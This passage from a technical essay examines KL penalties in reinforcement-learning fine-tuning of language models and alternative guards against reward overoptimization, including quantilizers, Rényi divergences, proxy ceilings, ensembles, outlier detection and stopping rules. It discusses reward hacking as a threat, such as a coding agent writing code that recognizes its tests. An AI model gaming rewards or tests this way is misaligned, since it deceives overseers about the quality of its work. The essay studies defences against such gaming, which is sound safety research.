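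The error matters less when the policy stays near its base. At β = 0.001, Tang and Munos found that the correct gradient and the *k*₃ loss traced similar curves of reward against KL, because the two directions of KL nearly agree when the policies are close. The difference was large when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing KL. The correct gradient reduced the KL steadily, while the *k*₃ loss made little progress. They suspect that long reasoning runs, which move far from the base, may also be affected.

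An incorrect gradient for the KL penalty doesn't make the logged KL wrong, because logging uses only the KL's value. But it makes β alone a poor indicator of how strongly the penalty constrained a run. Two runs with β = 0.05 may have been constrained quite differently, so the KL has to be measured.

### Which checkpoint is the base

KL also depends on the reference model, and there are several candidates because a model may go through pretraining, fine-tuning on demonstrations, preference training, training on verifiable reasoning problems, and then training with tools. RLHF usually measures KL from the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, because the reward model learned from responses like that model's. This reason to prefer one checkpoint doesn't apply when a program checks the answers, since the program was not trained on any model's responses. DAPO and the OLMo-2-7B run both started from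 pretrained models, so KL measured from those models includes what a model would ordinarily learn from demonstrations, such as how to lay out an answer.

Some methods change the reference policy during training. Liu and colleagues' ProRL keeps a KL penalty, with the correct *k*₂ loss, and periodically replaces the reference with a more recent version of the policy. They credit this with keeping long training runs stable while avoiding the performance loss that leads others to drop the penalty.

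After such a reset, the logged KL starts again from zero, and adding up the values from each stage can greatly understate the KL from the original policy. Suppose some score is normally distributed and each stage tilts the policy to raise the mean score by one standard deviation. Each stage then has a KL of 0.5 nats, and ten stages sum to 5. But the final policy's mean score is ten standard deviations above the original, which gives a KL of 50 nats from the original policy.

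Lambert describes a further shift in training with tools, where episodes can run past 20 turns and the main concern is drift between the policy being trained and the slightly different copy that wrote the responses. In the TMax experiments, instabilities increased beyond 10 turns and did not occur below five. Several newer methods therefore ignore tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. DPPO, for example, measures the disagreement by total variation distance. Ignoring these tokens makes each update more reliable but does not limit how far the policy moves from any earlier checkpoint over many updates.

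The right reference model depends on the question. To see what the latest training stage changed, a developer should measure from the checkpoint just before it. To see the total change since a model whose behaviour has been thoroughly tested, the developer should measure from that model, even if several stages have followed. Cohen and colleagues' argument about imitating people applies most directly when the reference is the pretrained model. A developer can estimate all of these divergences from the same samples, because each extra reference model only has to score text the policy has already written.

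### How much safety rests on the base policy

People who discuss AI safety online disagree about how much protection the KL term provided. Some note that the game-playing agents of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score well, and that language models have done this less. Possible explanations include scale, pretraining on human text, and training objectives that keep each policy update small. In their view, an agent trained in small steps is unlikely to try a drastic plan unless similar plans have already earned it reward.

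Without a KL penalty, training still takes small steps, but these don't limit the total change in the policy. DAPO's objective stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability beyond a factor of 1.28 per round of sampling. At that rate, a token's probability could go from one in a million to nearly one in 56 rounds. The token would need to keep earning reward in every round, as it would if it were part of a reliable exploit.

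Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning on a policy's own samples tends towards the high-reward solutions closest in KL to the starting policy, according to a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that Lambert cites. Lambert offers this as a reason why such training forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. But the tendency only affects which high-reward solution the policy reaches, so it would favour a reward hack if that were the closest one.

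The opposing view is that a KL penalty mostly constrains a model's sentences and does little to constrain its plans. It keeps the model from writing gibberish, but a heavily penalized model could still justify a blatant reward hack in fluent, natural paragraphs. The arithmetic largely supports this view. If a coding agent's base policy decides in one attempt out of 1,000 to write code that recognizes the tests, always deciding to do so adds 6.9 nats of KL. The agent can then continue much as the base policy would, adding little more.

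By the same arithmetic, the penalty offers some protection against plans the base policy would almost never form. Reliably adopting a plan with a base probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ takes 115 nats, so a 20-nat budget would allow it in at most about 18% of episodes. That is a weak restriction on a plan that would be catastrophic if carried out even once. It also holds only if the base policy gives the plan such a low probability, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives reason to doubt this for simple plans. If the base policy already learned to exploit tests at an earlier training stage, keeping the KL from it small offers no protection against that exploit.

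## Other signals of how hard a proxy has been optimized

Because KL is an average, a 20-nat budget gives weak protection against a rare catastrophic plan. Capping the probability ratio would be much stricter. If no response may become more than *e*²⁰ times as likely as it is under the base policy, a plan with a base probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ stays below 10⁻⁴¹. Researchers have proposed this cap and several other alternatives to KL, some of which are based on the reward model or the path of training instead of the distance between two policies.

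### The largest probability ratio

Write *M* for the largest value of π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) over all responses. When a leaked password goes from one in a million to 1%, *M* is 10,000 and its logarithm is 9.2 nats, while the KL is only 0.08. Let *c*(*y*) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm a response does. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]=\sum_y \pi(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;M\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,c(y)=M\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

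The optimized policy's average cost is at most *M* times the base policy's. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is, only that the base policy's average is tolerable. If the cost is 1 for one particular response and 0 for the rest, the optimized policy is at most *M* times as likely as the base policy to give that response.

Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built the *quantilizer* on this idea. It samples from the base policy's top fraction *q* of actions, ranked by proxy reward, so *M* is 1/*q*. On average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm as the base policy, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher proxy reward. The policy with the highest proxy reward under a cap of 1/*q* multiplies the base probability of each action by 1/*q*, starting with the highest-ranked,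 until the probabilities add up to 1, which takes exactly the top fraction *q*.

Best-of-*n* sampling makes no response more than *n* times as likely as under the base policy, so it has the same limit on expected harm as a 1/*n*-quantilizer, though it raises the proxy score a little less. Exponential tilting, which gives the highest expected proxy score for a given KL divergence, has no such limit when scores are normally distributed, because its probability ratio to the base policy grows without bound as the score rises.

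The Rényi divergences connect KL to the maximum ratio. For an order α above 1,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log\sum_y \pi(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. As α grows without limit, it approaches log *M*, where *M* is the largest ratio of the optimized policy's probability to the base policy's. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios.

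| Change to the base policy | KL, in nats | Rényi divergence of order 2 | log *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top 1% of responses | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Raise a one-in-a-million event to 1% | 0.08 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Tilt until normal scores rise by 3 standard deviations | 4.5 | 9 | unlimited |

The maximum ratio has the opposite weakness to KL, since it does not depend on how often a response occurs. If training raises a response's probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁰, log *M* is at least 23, although nobody will ever see that response. Log *M* is also never smaller than the KL, so at a KL of 200 nats the guarantee is worthless because its factor is at least *e*²⁰⁰.

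Nobody can measure *M* for a language model either, because samples show only the ratios of the responses they include. Those ratios are still worth looking at individually. Among 1,000 responses from the policy that leaks the password 1% of the time, about ten would have a log ratio near 9.2 and the rest near zero, which the average of 0.08 doesn't reveal. After long training, ordinary drift can make log ratios vary by tens of nats between responses, and the ten leaks would then be hard to pick out.

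The guarantee also depends on the kind of error in the proxy. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats true performance as the proxy reward plus an unstated part. Suppose the unstated part is never positive and averages at least −*k* over the demonstrations that define the base policy. A quantilizer's true performance is then at least its average proxy reward minus *k*/*q*. If the unstated part can be as high as *c*, the guaranteed minimum falls by a further *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 9 when *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.1. If the unstated part has no upper limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because a few excellent demonstrations could offset a disastrous one in the average.

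Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training networks to copy the best fraction of recorded human play. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, while the true reward was for staying up and moving ahead. Reinforcement learning on the proxy gamed all three tasks and earned less true reward than the quantilizers in each. The 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a car-driving task and on video pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The pinball networks may have had too little to copy, since there were only 380 recorded games and the top 1% of those is about four.

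Limits on each step compound over long tasks. An agent that may make each action up to 10 times more likely can make a sequence of 20 actions up to 10²⁰ times more likely. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the calculation is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization.

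The main objection to limiting optimization is that it reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that this safeguard is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere and not just where the proxy is wrong. The arithmetic supports this for ambitious goals. To raise a normally distributed score by 10 standard deviations, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about 2 × 10⁻²³, which makes its guarantee about harm very weak.

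### A ceiling on the proxy score

A developer can also cap the proxy score without limiting how far the policy moves. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) define the *proxy point* as the score beyond which more proxy reward means worse true performance. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two proxy rewards. One measured a reply's word overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The true reward was an average of other measures of text quality and diversity.

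Training on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, made the true reward rise and then fall. The effect of training on both was harder to predict. A surface fitted to the true reward as a function of the two proxy scores peaked at a different point from the pair of proxy points found by training on each reward alone. A developer who limits each reward model at its own proxy point may therefore set the wrong limits when the rewards are correlated.

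Their method reverses the usual roles of reward and KL. Instead of maximizing reward with a penalty on KL, one version minimizes KL while requiring each proxy score to reach its proxy point θᵢ:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\Big[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\sum_i \mu_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]-\theta_i\big)\Big].$$

Each weight μᵢ grows while its score is below the target and shrinks towards zero once the score is above it. Another version requires the scores to equal their targets, so that a reward model pulls its score back down if training on the others pushes it too high. Moskovitz and colleagues report that keeping the scores within these limits improved true performance.

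In theory, limiting a single proxy score is equivalent to limiting KL, because each target score matches one exponentially tilted policy. In practice, reinforcement learning also adds KL that has no effect on the score, and a limit on the score doesn't restrict it. A limit on the average score can also miss rare extremes. A policy that scores 1,000 on 1% of its responses and zero on the rest has the same average as one that always scores 10.

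The larger difficulty is finding the proxy point, which requires measuring the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues first found it with many training runs, and then with an algorithm that searches for the best targets during a single run while periodically checking the true reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to one learned reward model. It trained several policies without a KL penalty, plotted their proxy scores against a gold model's scores, and used the most conservative proxy point. That value is valid only for that reward model, because proxy scores have no common unit.

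*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses the word "threshold" differently, to mean the minimum score a policy must reach on a secondary goal. These thresholds keep scores on those goals from falling too low, but they don't limit how hard training can optimize any goal.

### Disagreement and outliers in the reward model

If a reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar text, it may be possible to detect trouble in the reward model directly. One sign is disagreement within an ensemble, which Coste and colleagues turned into a penalty. For *k* reward models, their variance-penalized score is

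$$R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\Big(R_i-\frac1k\sum_j R_j\Big)^2,$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five models give one response scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 5.8. Both average 2.0. With λ = 0.5, the first keeps a score of 2.0 and the second drops to 0.2, because four of the models do not support the fifth.

In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence, neither this score nor the lowest of the five led to overoptimization, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Averaging the five models without a penalty did lead to overoptimization with those noisy labels. Ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single model's by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO without a KL penalty, they reduced but did not eliminate overoptimization.

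The members of each ensemble in these experiments shared a pretrained model and a set of comparisons, and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. If the labelers all overrated confident answers, all five models would overrate them too, and the variance would be close to zero. Disagreement therefore detects errors caused by chance in training but misses errors that every member learned from the data.

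Wang and colleagues found ensembles less helpful. They tried an average and a variance-penalized version, following Coste and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues. The peak gold rewards were 0.94 and 1.00, lower than either PPO or GRPO reached with a single model. The timing of the comparisons may explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Coste and colleagues compared policies after a fixed amount of training, when an overoptimized policy has already lost some of its gains, while Wang and colleagues compared each method at its best point. Ensembles are more attractive to a developer who has no gold reward for deciding when to stop training.

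*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains one reward model to be pessimistic instead of comparing several. It trains the model against the policy that would result from rejection sampling, which draws several responses and uses the reward model to choose among them. The model learns to give this policy's responses low scores while still predicting the human comparisons as well as possible, so high scores that fitting the data doesn't require tend to come down. Because the opposing policy comes from sampling, the method doesn't have to train a second network against a changing reward model.

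Reward models also offer a signal from inside the network. For each response, take the vector of activations *h* just before the final score, and let *m* and *S* be the mean and covariance of these vectors over base-policy responses. A standard measure of how unusual the response looks is

$$d^2(h)=(h-m)^{\top}S^{-1}(h-m).$$

If the vectors have 128 dimensions and are roughly normal, *d*² averages 128 with a standard deviation of 16, so a response at 250 is a clear outlier. (This *d* is unrelated to the square root of KL.) A developer can count the outliers among the trained policy's responses without knowing the true reward or any token probabilities. If only 1% of responses are outliers, each one is still counted, but their effect on KL would be small.

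InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to a reward model that compresses its representation of a response to the information that predicts preferences. Overoptimized responses tended to be outliers in the compressed representation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes using such early-stopping indicators to halt training before quality collapses, without changing the proxy. However, an unusually good answer can also be an outlier, and a bad answer can look normal if the reward model has learned to ignore its flaws. InfoRM reached a peak gold reward of 0.87 as a baseline in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but that result concerns training on InfoRM's scores, not using outliers to decide when to stop.

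### When the path bends away from the proxy

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) look at how quickly the proxy reward is still rising in a decision process with finitely many states and actions. A policy's reward depends linearly on its occupancy measure, so each reward function is a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and the angle between two directions measures how much the reward functions differ. The possible occupancy measures form a solid shape with flat faces.

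Training first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it turns and follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy most, which may lower the true reward.

The stopping rule follows from the angles. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy is moving, and let θ be the largest angle that the designer believes could separate the proxy from the true reward. The true reward could then be up to φ + θ away from the direction of movement, and it falls if this angle exceeds 90 degrees. That is possible exactly when cos φ < sin θ. Since the proxy rises at a rate proportional to cos φ, training should stop when

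$$\frac{J_{1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert,$$

where *J*₁ is the average proxy reward, η the occupancy measure, and *R*₁ the proxy's direction within the space of possible changes. With θ at 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy rises at less than half of its greatest possible rate. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the other way round, but its theorem has it as above.)

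A two-dimensional example shows how the rule can stop training when the true reward could still rise. Suppose the proxy points 60 degrees above the horizontal and the policy meets a horizontal ceiling. As the policy slides right along the ceiling, it gains proxy reward at cos 60°, or half the full rate. If θ is 40 degrees, the rule stops training at the ceiling, because 0.5 is less than sin θ, which is 0.64. A true reward pointing 100 degrees above the horizontal would have fallen by 0.17 per unit of further movement, so stopping was right in that case. But a true reward pointing 20 degrees above the horizontal is also 40 degrees from the proxy, and it would have risen by 0.94 per unit.

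Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in gridworlds, tree-shaped environments and random decision processes with up to 512 states. They added an entropy bonus of varying strength to favour random behaviour, which is equivalent to a KL penalty from a uniformly random base policy. Each run used ten proxies lying between the true reward and an unrelated one. In 19.3% of their 30,400 data points, the true reward fell at some stage as optimization increased. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, and less when the proxy was close to the true reward.

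The rule needs a reliable estimate of the angle θ, though it does not need the true reward at every step. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or from the amount of training data. If the estimate is too low, the policy may do as badly as one trained with no limit. Occupancy measures also take a lot of computation outside small environments, and sampled estimates are noisy. The rule is also insensitive to rare events. If a state goes from one visit in a million to 1% of visits, its coordinate in the occupancy measure rises by only about 0.01, however harmful the state is.

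They also derive an objective for finding the best policy, rather than just a stopping point on one path. The quantity to maximize is the component of the occupancy measure in the proxy's direction minus tan θ times the component perpendicular to it. Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty has a similar structure, with the proxy's correlation in place of the angle.

### Allowing for errors in the reward

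Wang and colleagues question whether distance is the right thing to limit. They argue that staying near a reference policy suppresses valuable improvement and leaves open what the objective should be. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), assumes that for each prompt the true scores of all possible responses may differ from the proxy scores by a total of at most δ. It then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is how much better the best policy would have done under whatever scores turn out to be true:

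$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\lVert s-r\rVert_1\le\delta}\Big[\max_i s_i-\sum_i \pi_i s_i\Big].$$

Suppose four responses have proxy scores of 3, 2.5, 1 and 0, and δ is 2. A policy that always gives the first response risks a regret of 1.5, since the second might really be worth 4.5. The best policy gives the first response 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%, which cuts the largest possible regret to 0.94. In general, the method lowers a threshold *t* and gives each response above it a probability of (*rᵢ* − *t*)/δ. If δ is small, any remaining probability goes to the top response.

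An older form of robust optimization maximizes the worst-case reward instead of minimizing the worst-case regret. In the same example, it would give the first two responses equal probability regardless of which one the proxy scores higher, because it protects against errors by spreading probability out. Wang and colleagues prove that minimizing worst-case regret yields at least as much true reward when the proxy ranks responses correctly but gets the sizes of their scores wrong.

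A prompt has too many possible responses to list, so the implementation adds a bonus to the proxy scores in each GRPO group, mostly for responses with a high score but a low probability. KL only sets the size of the error budget, δ = δ₀ + α KL(π‖π₀). This choice is justified by the same entropy inequality that limits reward gains, applied to the size of the proxy's error instead of the reward. The inequality bounds the average error by a multiple of the KL plus a term that involves only the base policy, so the implementation treats that term as a constant and lets the budget grow with KL. If the errors are heavy-tailed under the base policy, the term is infinite and the inequality gives no reason to expect that KL tracks the error.

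The experiments trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of comparisons. Gold reward peaked at 0.79 with worst-case reward, at a KL of 33.3 nats, and at 1.43 with worst-case regret, at 32.5 nats. The two policies were almost equally far from the base policy, but the worst-case regret policy had gained nearly twice as much gold reward. Across all the methods, the peaks occurred between 27 and 45 nats, and a peak at a higher KL did not mean a higher gold reward.

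The comparison has two weaknesses. The proxy and the gold model are both versions of DeBERTa, a language model often used for scoring text, so they may share mistakes that would count as true reward. The researchers also used a stronger reward model to help choose the error budget and other settings. A developer who has only human comparisons would have to use some of those comparisons to choose the settings.

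The next table compares the signals on four practical questions.

| Signal | Comparable across training methods? | Reacts to rare, extreme outcomes? | Computable without the true reward? | Tested against a true or gold reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | Yes, for the same base policy | Yes, even to those too rare to matter | Exactly for quantilizers, only a lower estimate for trained models | Three simulated tasks, with mixed results against imitation |
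| Rényi divergence of order 2 or more | Yes, for the same base policy | Yes, more at higher orders | Yes, but sampled estimates are noisy | As a training penalty, by Zhang and colleagues |
| Ceiling on the proxy score | Only with the same reward model | Only if they move the average score | No, the ceiling comes from true-reward measurements | Yes, on short dialogues with a stand-in for quality |
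| Ensemble disagreement | Only with the same ensemble | Yes, where the members disagree | Yes | Yes, with conflicting results |
| Representation outliers | Only with the same reward model | Yes, if the representation separates them | Yes | InfoRM as a training reward, by Wang and colleagues |
| Geometric stopping rule | Yes, within one environment | Hardly | Yes, given a reliable limit on the angle | Yes, in small simulated environments |
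| Robust regret | No, it is a training objective and not a gauge | Only within the error budget | Yes, once the developer has set the budget | Yes, on one small model |
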